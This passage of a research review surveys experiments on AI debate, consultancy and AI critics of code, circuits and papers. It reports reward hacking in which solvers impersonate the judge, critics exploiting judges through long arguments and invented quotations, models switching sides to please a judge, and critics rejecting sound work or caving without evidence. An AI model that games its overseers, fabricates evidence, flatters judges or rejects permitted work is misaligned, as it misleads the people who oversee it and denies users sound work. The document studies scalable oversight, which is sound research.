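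For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with the judge but no critic. The model soon learned to fool the judge, a failure known as *reward hacking*, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two. With a critic, the judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This second result is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when a model starts to get worse, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

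The critic itself behaved much worse. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. In one version, the instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to flaws that mattered, but the reward still trained it to attack and nitpick as much as a critic told to attack. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did not measure its precision. About three quarters of the solutions had the right answer by then, so a critic that opposed all of them would have been wrong about the verdict about three times in four. Some of the trained critic's complaints about skipped steps were fair, however.

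The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no length limit, its critiques kept getting longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to cap critiques at 50 to 150 words, which also cut short some explanations that might have helped. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for part of the damage. In a similar 2026 experiment with easier problems, Wells and colleagues also found that the solver became more accurate while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

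An assigned critic can improve a solution even when many of its objections are bad, because a solver facing constant attack does best by getting the answer right. The same critic is much less useful for listing the solution's real flaws.

The DeepMind team also checked whether the critic could have done better. Using the correct answers, they first trained it to say whether each solution was right, and it learned to do so accurately. Then they rewarded it for bringing a weaker judge to the correct verdict, which meant defending good solutions as well as attacking bad ones. This was much harder, and the critic improved only slowly.

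## AI debaters and critics that choose their own side

The critic in Google DeepMind's training experiment was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, so it learned to attack good solutions as well as bad ones. An alternative is to let the model choose its side. A critic that thinks a solution is right could then say so, which would make its objections better evidence of a flaw. It would resemble a sincere critic, if an AI model can hold a view.

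As with assigned debate, most of the experiments measure persuasion or the judge's accuracy, not recall or precision.

### What counts as a model's own view

Researchers can't check whether an AI model held a view before anyone asked for it, so they treat an answer as the model's view if the model gives it every time, however they word the question.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The rest were controversies, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) had to take a clear position in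 50 words or fewer. Each model answered each question several times, and its most common answer became its stance. The researchers then reworded the questions and kept only the 145 on which none of the four models changed its stance.

The models almost always gave the same answer each time they were asked one of those questions. Carro's team measured this with *entropy*, which is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and about 1.10 when it divides its answers evenly between the two positions and a refusal to choose. Average entropy ranged from 0.011 for Claude to 0.021 for o3. A question has an entropy of 0.45 if one of six answers differs from the rest, so these averages imply that each model gave the same answer every time on at least 140 of the 145 questions.

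This is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had already removed the questions on which rewording changed a model's answer, which made up more than half of the original set. Many of the remaining questions are also easy, such as whether a student should search the internet for answers during an online exam. A model trained to give conventional advice will condemn cheating every time, whether or not that counts as a belief. Carro's team describe their method as relatively weak.

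Consistency also fails to capture much of what makes a sincere human critic useful. Hitchens had spent years on Mother Teresa, and Sergeant V had watched Hamas train. A model can give the same answer six times without having examined anything its opponent missed.

### Roger's objection to assigned consultants

Assigned sides also affect consultancy, the single-model method that researchers compare with debate. In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) argued that forcing the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy look worse than it needs to, and proposed letting the consultant pick its answer.

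In Roger's version, the consultant chooses an answer and justifies it, and its reward is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. After training, people take the consultant's choice as the final answer. The consultant gets the most reward by convincing the judge, so if the truth is easier to argue for, training should push it towards the truth, even if it would otherwise try to deceive people.

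Suppose the best case for the true answer leaves the judge 80% sure of it, and the best case for the false answer leaves the judge 60% sure of it. An assigned consultant argues for each answer half the time. The judge accepts whichever case is presented, since either seems more likely right than wrong, and so is right on half the questions. A consultant free to choose picks the more convincing case, which is always the true answer, so the judge is always right. A judge who knew to reject any case that left them less than 70% sure would do just as well with an assigned consultant, but that would require unusually good calibration.

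If the two figures are reversed, the free consultant is always wrong, while the assigned version is still right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew they had such a question should toss a coin instead of asking an AI. That is true, but it doesn't help much because people usually won't know which questions these are.

Roger also described cases in which open consultancy would beat debate, including one with an erratic judge. Suppose arguments for the true answer score 60 for convincingness on average and those for the false answer score 50, but each score varies independently with a standard deviation of 30. A debate judge who compares one argument from each side picks the true answer only 59% of the time. A consultant who is free to choose a side can't predict the random part, so it does best by always defending the answer with the higher average, which is the true one.

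The free consultant can also work out the answer first and then argue for whatever it finds. This helps on long mathematical problems, where an assigned consultant has little use for an honest calculation because half the time the result will contradict the answer it has to defend.

Two replies to Roger's post challenge parts of this. One commenter pointed out that the erratic-judge example assumes an argument is equally convincing with or without a rival beside it. A model can write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who sees only one might accept it, but the purpose of debate is to make the judge compare the two.

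The other reply, from a researcher who had run experiments with assigned sides, was that if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything, without supervising the model. Assigning sides removes that shortcut, which is a good reason to do it in an experiment. But it also makes a low score for assigned consultancy a poor estimate of how people would do with an ordinary AI adviser, which normally gives its best answer.

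Roger gave a 70% probability that, if researchers trained the consultant, open consultancy would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on reading-comprehension questions. The first large comparison of assigned and open versions came a few months later, but it involved no training, so it could not test this prediction.

### The same transcripts, sorted by belief

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind made that comparison in 2024. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and consultant and four models of equal or lesser ability as judges. Assigned debate gave little help to judges who could already see everything the debaters could. On text questions of this kind, only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5, did significantly better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037).

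For the open versions, the researchers asked Gemini which answer it thought was right, then selected the existing transcripts in which it defended that answer. In open debate, the opposing debater had to defend the other answer. Gemini's own answers were right on 88% of the questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with pictures.

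In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe Gemini when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When Gemini had an opponent, judges were much more likely to reject its wrong choices and slightly less likely to accept its right ones.

Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose Gemini picks the right answer on 84 of 100 questions. Suppose also that a consultancy judge accepts 90% of its choices, right or wrong, while a debate judge accepts 85% of the right choices and rejects 40% of the wrong ones.

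| | Judge is right | Judge accepts a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always trust the model | 84 | 16 |
| Open consultancy | 77 | 14 |
| Open debate | 78 | 10 |

These acceptance rates are invented, but the trade-off follows the pattern Kenton's team found. Trusting the model gives the most right answers, which is why Roger would use the consultant's choice directly. But a developer who rewards whatever the judge accepts would reward a third fewer wrong answers with debate than with consultancy. In the team's actual results, open consultancy was more accurate than open debate on the hidden-text questions. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

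The researchers sorted old transcripts in which Gemini had always been told which answer to defend, so the experiment can't show whether it would have argued differently for a side it chose. Judges accepted wrong answers more often when Gemini believed them than when it defended them only because they were assigned. Kenton's team suspect that the questions Gemini gets wrong are also harder for the judge. Gemini might also argue better for wrong answers it believes, and this design can't separate the two explanations.

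The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge did not use it. Judge accuracy therefore understates how many flaws the debaters found.

### Arguing with and against a stable stance

After establishing each model's stance, Carro's team first tested whether the model would keep it. They asked each model to choose which side to defend before a judge, whom they described as someone likely to disagree with the model's stance. For example, if a model had put duty above revenge, they described the judge as a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when given no description of the judge.

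Letting a model choose its side is therefore not enough to make it sincere. A model trained to win may choose whichever side it predicts the judge will favor. Roger's consultant would do this by design, and Roger hopes that the easiest side to argue for is usually the true one.

Each side had three turns of up to about 200 words. Every model debated every other, and each argued both sides of all 145 questions. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers told it to be objective instead of giving it the personality they had described. They rated persuasiveness on the scale used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning.

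All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own stance than when they argued against it. In consultancy, models also won more often with a stance that matched their own, whether they had chosen it or the researchers had assigned it. In Nemeth's experiment, by contrast, assigning someone to object removed the benefit of a sincere dissenter, but the listeners knew about the assignment.

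But the judge's own opinions could explain the whole effect. Suppose the judge condemns exam cheating regardless of the arguments, and all four debaters condemn it too. Each debater will win when it argues for its own stance and lose when it argues against it, even if sincerity makes no difference to its arguments. Having both models argue both sides makes the contest between them fair but doesn't solve this problem. The judge did have strong preferences. Over the 24 verdicts on each question, it chose the same position 84.5% of the time on average, even though different models were defending it. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part.

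A better test would use questions on which two models have opposite, stable stances. Researchers could have both models argue for the same position before the same judge, so that only one is sincere. If the sincere model still won more often, after accounting for its general skill, the judge's preferences couldn't be the reason.

Speaking order also affected who won. When the models took turns, the second speaker could answer the first and also spoke last. The second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in every pairing except o3 against Gemini. Critics usually speak after the person who made the proposal, so they may have the same advantage whether or not they believe their own criticism.

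The researchers gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that a debater had written about the same question, one for its own stance and one against it, without revealing which was which. For all four debater models, GPT-5-chat judged the arguments *against* the debater's stance to be clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence and to attack the opponent more.

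So the insincere arguments seemed better but lost more debates. Carro's team suggest that lying takes effort, which in people can lead to longer, more elaborate stories that readers mistake for quality, but they say it is unclear how far this applies to AI. The word limit also left little room for longer arguments. A simpler explanation is that the insincere arguments seemed better because of the position they defended, not the debater's belief, since an unpopular position needs more defending. Someone who argues that a student should cheat has to attack the usual view and give reasons, while someone who argues against cheating can rely on the reader's agreement.

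The two findings may not conflict. A reader can think one side wrote the better essay and still believe the other side is right. The experiment also used different AI models to pick the winners and to assess the arguments, so part of the difference could come from differences in how the models judge. Human judges might disagree with both.

None of the 145 questions has a correct answer, so nobody could check whether the extra attacks identified real flaws, or what share of all the attacks did. At most, the result suggests that telling a model to argue against its own view makes it engage more with the opposing case, as a devil's advocate should.

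### Models that really disagreed

When two models give different answers to the same question, each can defend its own answer, so neither has to argue for a falsehood on purpose. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were much weaker models that could answer only about 20% of these questions alone.

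The researchers tried three ways of helping the judge. In debate, both models had to keep defending their original answers. In "double consultancy", each model made its case without seeing the other's. In "disagreement resolution", the models looked for the crux of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer at any turn.

| | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
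| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always trust the better model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

When two sincere models debated, these judges did no better than if they had tossed a coin to choose between the two answers. Letting the debaters change their minds, which is called disagreement resolution, helped a lot with one pair and a little with the other, but the average was still slightly below what the judge would have scored by always believing the better model. The judge also had little to do, because the models came to agree on at least 96% of the questions and the judge accepted nearly everything they agreed on, including their shared mistakes. With a stronger judge, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

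The human forecasters who argued about AI risk for eight weeks barely changed their views, whereas these models usually abandoned their positions within five turns. GPT-4o's switches seem to have had little to do with the evidence. At the points where it could stay or switch, it abandoned right answers 86% of the time and wrong ones 87%. Kimi abandoned right answers less often than wrong ones, 27% of the time compared with 48%.

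GPT-4o was also one of the models that gave such steady answers to Carro's moral questions. The topics were different, and Jiang's team had told it to cooperate, but the contrast shows that a model can give the same answer to every rewording of a question and still drop it as soon as somebody disagrees. Some researchers therefore treat the ability to defend a position under pressure as a better test of belief, though a model that kept its position regardless of the arguments would also pass.

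Jiang and colleagues did not assign the models their positions, leaving that to future work, so their experiment can't show whether sincere debaters did better or worse than assigned ones would have.

### A critic that may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal gave the critic more freedom than Kenton's team had. One copy of a model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed and argued for that verdict. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, a form of open consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer defending its own solution. Neither copy had to defend an answer it considered wrong. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic couldn't help just by quoting text hidden from the judge.

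The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. A judge with 80% precision and 60% recall at spotting wrong solutions has an F1 of 69%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for spotting wrong solutions and the F1 for recognising right ones, so a judge can't score well by giving the same verdict every time.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic (points) |
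|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. So the critic did not simply make judges harsher, as disliking a conclusion did to people in Gampa's experiments. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same gain.

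The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions for the judge, because the judge then did better without a critic than it had before. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that their original instructions had encouraged scepticism, which made the judge reject many more right solutions without catching many more wrong ones. Those instructions seem to have raised the judge's threshold for accepting a solution, while adding a critic improved its ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

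In one example, a programming task was to build a tree of *n* connected points in which the sizes of all the branches, counted from every point downwards, add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other point hangs directly from the top one. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave the example of three points, where a total of 3 is impossible because the minimum is 5. The judge checked this and changed its verdict.

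Most of the critic's effect on the verdicts came from that first message. When the researchers removed all later speeches, judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time, and their scores did not change significantly. An organisation using such a critic to check finished work could therefore save most of the cost of a debate. The experiment did not address whether the later exchanges would help in training.

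Two conditions distinguished the pairings that improved from those that didn't:

- **The critic has to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions.** Being better at checking solutions than at writing them was not enough, since that was true of the critic in all five pairings. In the two that failed, the critic was about as good as the judge.
- **The judge has to check what the critic says.** The successful judges did their own checking in at least nine out of ten of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed after full debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the figure fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 67% to 53%.

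In one failure, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result when *n* was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for that case, and confidently accepted the program. The critic had pointed out the flaw, as also happened in many of the logic debates that Kenton's judge got wrong.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The researchers suggest measuring both on a small sample of problems with known answers before relying on a critic. The advice is sensible but hardest to follow for research plans and other work without known answers.

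### What a forced critic might add

Elasky's team did not rerun the same problems with a critic that had to attack every solution. Their gains come from adding a critic to a one-sided defence, and might have been larger or smaller if the critic could not agree. Kenton's sorted transcripts, Carro's moral debates and Jiang's disagreements don't include that comparison either.

A forced critic might find more flaws. The free critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions, especially on the logic puzzles, and seldom made up objections to right ones. Having to object might make a critic recheck a solution it would otherwise have accepted.

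A critic forced to object to every solution would also have to object to the right ones. Suppose that 30 out of 100 solutions are wrong. A critic that can choose whether to object does so for 28 solutions and is right about 24 of them, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 86%. A forced critic objects to all 100 and finds the real flaw in 27 of the wrong ones, so its recall is 90% and its precision is 27%.

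Whether the three extra flaws are worth 69 more false alarms depends on the judge. A judge that checks every objection carefully could catch all three flaws and dismiss the false alarms, though this would take some time, while one that takes the critic's word would reject all 70 right solutions. Even a judge that does neither loses useful evidence, because a forced critic can never agree that a solution is right, as a free critic can.

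## AI reviewers told to find fault with code and papers

Experiments on AI review come closer than the debate experiments to comparing a critic that must object with one that may agree. Researchers can give a model the same text twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions to be harsh. They can also plant errors in a text and keep a clean copy, so most of the studies below measure both recall and false alarms.

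### Bugs caught and bugs invented

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) showed people a model's criticisms of the answers they were evaluating. People who saw the criticisms reported more flaws of every severity in about the same time, although the increase was largest for minor flaws. They also rated the answers lower, perhaps because they noticed real problems, or perhaps because a list of complaints made them stricter.

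OpenAI then built CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid programmers to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to check that an existing AI critic sometimes missed them. The programmers also ranked critiques of the altered code, and the team used these rankings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4. It caught many more of the hidden bugs than other experienced programmers did, even though those programmers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

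It also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and the models that reported the most false bugs also tended to catch the most real ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques of a program and choosing the one with the highest score, which was its predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus raised recall and lowered precision, but they did not know which setting would be best for training.

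When programmers started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they disagreed with, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

### Telling a model to be harsher

CriticGPT's designers adjusted the critic through training and search. Most users can only change the instructions, and in *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing them. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and reduced each to its hypothesis and experimental plan, without the results. The conference's referees had given 641 of the papers high marks for soundness and 458 low marks. Twelve models judged whether each plan was sound.

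The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment. The aggressive prompt told the model to answer "low soundness" unless the idea and the design were clearly strong and well justified. A verdict under the standard prompt is about as close as these experiments get to a model's sincere opinion, and the aggressive prompt makes the same model something like an assigned critic. These are the results for the average model, with precision calculated from the two rejection rates:

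| Prompt | Weak plans rejected (of 458) | Sound plans rejected (of 641) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 119 | 53 | 26% | 69% |
| Aggressive | 367 | 409 | 80% | 47% |

The aggressive prompt tripled recall, but its precision was only five points higher than the 42% a critic would get by rejecting every plan without reading it.

The signal detection model used earlier for human referees can estimate, from each AI model's two rejection rates, how well it distinguishes weak plans from sound ones. Two models rejected all or nearly all the plans under the aggressive prompt, which leaves no usable estimate for them. For the other ten, the ability to distinguish the plans fell or hardly changed. So the harsher instructions lowered the models' threshold for objecting without making them better at recognising a weak plan. Disliking a conclusion had much the same effect on the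 people in Gampa's experiments.

Lowering a reviewer's threshold for rejecting plans can still be an improvement if the threshold was too high. With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 28% of the weak plans. With the aggressive prompt, it rejected 72% of them and still approved 66% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 started with a better balance, rejecting 65% of the weak plans and approving 75% of the sound ones, but with the aggressive prompt it rejected all 1,099 plans.

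The referees' marks are an imperfect standard for judging the models, because the referees had read the full papers, including the results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models saw. Models given the standard prompt still approved 65% of the plans these researchers judged unsound, and models given the aggressive prompt still rejected about two thirds of those judged sound.

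A model can also pick up a harsh instruction that nobody meant to give. Many AI agents now save notes about a user and read them in later sessions. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), simulated users described a setback caused by careless feedback, such as a report that someone had approved without checking, and were frustrated at being reassured when they needed correcting. Five Claude models wrote notes about these conversations, and about 92% of the notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work.

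The models evaluated 40 sound arguments in a fresh session. Without a note, they claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of them. With a note, Opus 4.8 claimed to find flaws in 46%, Fable 5 in 54%, Opus 4.7 in 61% and Sonnet 5 in 65%. Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect. Sonnet 4.6 missed the error in 29% of incorrect maths solutions with such a note, compared with 22% without one.

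The users had a fair complaint, and nobody had asked for objections to sound work. Each note made a permanent instruction out of one person's bad experience. The main results for the harsh notes all come from sound or strong work, so they show the false alarms the notes caused but not how many extra real flaws the notes helped the models find.

### Correct circuits that models reject

Some models reject good work without being told to presume it is bad. Hardware engineers describe a chip's circuits in code and then run slow, expensive simulations to check it. Some now ask an AI model to review the code first. Mahmud (2026) tested such reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* on 114 pairs of modules. One module in each pair was correct and the other had a bug, which simulation confirmed. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by AI code generators. The reviewer saw one module at a time with its specification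 and could call it correct or buggy, or abstain.

Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. But they rejected between 2% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 59% (GPT-4.1) of the correct ones. Together, the 12 models made 325 false rejections and missed bugs 59 times.

Half the modules in the experiment had bugs, which makes critics that reject a lot look better than they would if bugs were rarer. If only one module in ten were faulty, GPT-4.1 would correctly reject about 10 out of 100 modules and wrongly reject about 53, for a precision of 16%. Haiku would find nearly as many of the bugs with one or two false rejections, for a precision of about 86%.

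Mahmud read the false rejections and found that the models had misapplied rules of the hardware language, invented requirements that were not in the specification, or treated legal constructs as errors. The models could also reach a correct verdict for a false reason. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but identified the real defect in only 41% of them. An organisation that counted only verdicts would overestimate such a critic.

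Part of the problem was that the default format required models to give a verdict before their reasons. In 15 responses, the model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion while working through the logic in its explanation. In one, it approved a circuit and then wrote that the circuit did the reverse of what the specification required.

Mahmud tested two possible remedies separately on the three models that gained most from using both. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the model to trace the circuit step by step, but still asking for the verdict first, lowered accuracy by about one point. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct modules. After declaring a module buggy, a model seems to produce reasons that support the verdict, or at least rarely revises it.

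### Errors planted in research papers

A research paper is much longer than a hardware module, and a referee has to find the faulty passage as well as give a verdict. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, 15 on astrophysics and 15 on machine learning. The errors were in the mathematics, numbers, citations or general argument, and ranged from subtle to blatant. The AI reviewers read these copies and a clean copy of each paper.

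Three models worked with two prompts: a single sentence asking for a referee's report, and 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how. The table gives the share of planted errors each model found.

| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
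| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |

The long prompt raised recall in five of the six comparisons, and not simply by making the models object more. It cut GPT-5.5's objections on the clean machine-learning papers from 131 to 69, and the clearly false ones from 12 to 9. The effect was less favourable for Claude, whose share of clearly false objections on the clean astrophysics papers rose from 1% to 5%. Telling a model what to check still worked much better than telling Ho's models to presume the worst.

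Instructions also determined whether a model used its tools. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, found 29% of the astrophysics errors with the short prompt and 61% with the long one. It only read the paper and replied when given the short prompt, but wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' claims when given the long one. It never looked up a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical, a reviewer that the team built, has to retrieve the cited papers, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with at most 27% for any other system. This advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models had already been trained on that literature.

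For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to clean papers were clearly false. Mathematical objections were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These rates leave out ambiguous objections, and other AI models did most of the judging. A human checked the detection results for only one paper.

The best of these systems found a larger share of the planted errors than the *BMJ*'s human reviewers did in Schroter's experiment, but the papers and errors differed. Faulty reasoning may be harder to spot than a wrong number. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) built *ProReviewer*, which logs evidence for each criticism. It found 27% of the logical errors planted in another set of papers, compared with 21% for the strongest rival.

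### Critics that check each other

A second AI reviewer could check the first one's objections for false alarms. Qiu and Gill (2026) tried this in *Adversarial Review*, using two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. One copy, the reviewer, assesses code. The other, the critic, then looks for bad objections in the review and for bugs it missed. They exchange messages until they agree or reach five rounds.

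The test used 100 real code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Another AI model compared each system's comments with the human reviewers' and gave an F1 score.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Reviewer and critic, original prompt | 0.457 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Three reviewers and a fourth who combines their reports | 0.501 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
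| Reviewer and critic, revised prompt | 0.533 |

With the original prompt, adding a critic gave a worse result than using the reviewer alone. Qiu and Gill found two ways the exchange failed. In one example, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three tentative worries. The critic agreed with all of them and added another speculation. The judge marked three of the final review's five comments as fabricated.

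In another example, the reviewer approved a faulty change and the critic raised a real concern. The reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final report left out the bug. The same arrangement produced false alarms in one case and a missed flaw in the other. Both times the two copies had to reach agreement, which was easier than checking the code.

The revised prompt made it harder to agree without evidence. The critic now had to accept the review, cite code that contradicted it, or say that it had a concern it couldn't support with code. If the critic raised an unsupported concern, the reviewer had to find code that settled the matter and use it to decide whether to keep the objection. This gave the best score of the five, but the lead over two independent reviewers is small, and Qiu and Gill wrote the new prompt after studying failures on the same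 benchmark. The scoring also penalises valid comments that no human reviewer made.

The original version did better when the aim was to write code. On 105 programming problems, the share of correct programs rose from 77% without review to 87% with the reviewer and critic. A false alarm may matter little there if the programmer's response to it is harmless, but it isn't always harmless. In one repair task, the review included a question about what would happen if someone used a function separately, which was unrelated to the reported problem. The critic did not reject the question, the programming agent added code to address it, and the repair failed its tests. A simpler repair written without review had passed.

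Telling AI reviewers to attack doesn't reliably prevent false agreement either. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for flaws in widely used software. Maintainers need such reports to be accurate. The makers of the program curl closed their bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Agarwal told some agents to argue for each suspected flaw and others to refute it. This process eliminated about 79% of roughly 171 candidates.

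But ten reviewers unanimously endorsed a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that did not exist. Another agent, which started without the earlier discussion, showed this by compiling and testing the software. The reviewers also unanimously rejected a real flaw in another program. Nobody knows how many other rejected candidates were real flaws, so the 79% doesn't measure accuracy.

### Is a different model a different mind?

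Copies of one model share its blind spots, so a model from another company might catch errors they miss. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* by planting 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, a significant improvement.

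The two models found somewhat different errors. Both found 41% of the errors that either found, compared with 52% for separate reviews by the same model. But GPT-5.4 may also just be a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher alone than the original model did. A test of whether using different models helps, apart from their skill, would have to pair the original model with a different one that finds equally many errors.

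Song left out one run of the original model because 92% of that run's error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had saved them. The model's other reviews have no raw output to check them against, so the comparison needs repeating.

Other results suggest that a different model helps more than another copy, but not always by much. When Mahmud asked the same model for five verdicts on each circuit, all five agreed on 93–94% of the circuits, and a majority vote did not improve accuracy. A vote among three models from different companies only matched the best single model, at 97.4%. In Agarwal's project, a critic from another company rejected about five candidates that had passed all earlier reviews. Song also cites research by Kim and colleagues in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

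Models from rival companies may have learned from many of the same texts, and a reviewer told to attack has no more evidence than one told to be fair. In Agarwal's OpenSSL case, running the software settled a question that ten more opinions could not.

### Who is responsible for the whole

A flaw may also survive because each critic looks at only one part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how to balance them.

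The teams put less weight on safety than the single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two of the other models and 5 or less with the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everyone. Nobody could finish a part until the reviewer approved it. In another version, they told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

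Making one programmer the safety lead was more effective. The lead was responsible for the finished system and could change anyone's files. This worked well with three of the five models, and best when the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements. The combination was also the most reliable remedy on a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation.

The agents' records suggest that teams did worse because they were less likely to test the complete system, notice harmful results and try to fix them. Across the models, single agents' programs caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams' programs, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers allowed for whether any agent had done these things. Programmers in a team tended to keep to their own part even when they saw a problem elsewhere. The explanation is weaker for the news recommender,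 where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. The AI model that labelled the behaviours also knew how each program had performed, which may have influenced its labels.

The safety lead was an assigned critic with more power than most. It could delay a decision, as the Church's promoter of the faith could, and it could also fix the fault itself. The experiment does not separate the effect of responsibility from that of authority. All the agents were Claude models.

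### Why some critics approve too much and others reject too much

Four models took both Ho's test on research plans and Mahmud's test on circuits. They erred mostly by approving weak work in Ho's test, but mostly by rejecting good work in Mahmud's.

| Model | Weak plans approved | Sound plans rejected | Buggy circuits accepted | Correct circuits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 25% | 4% | 29% |
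| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 5% | 3% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 4% | 1% | 5% |
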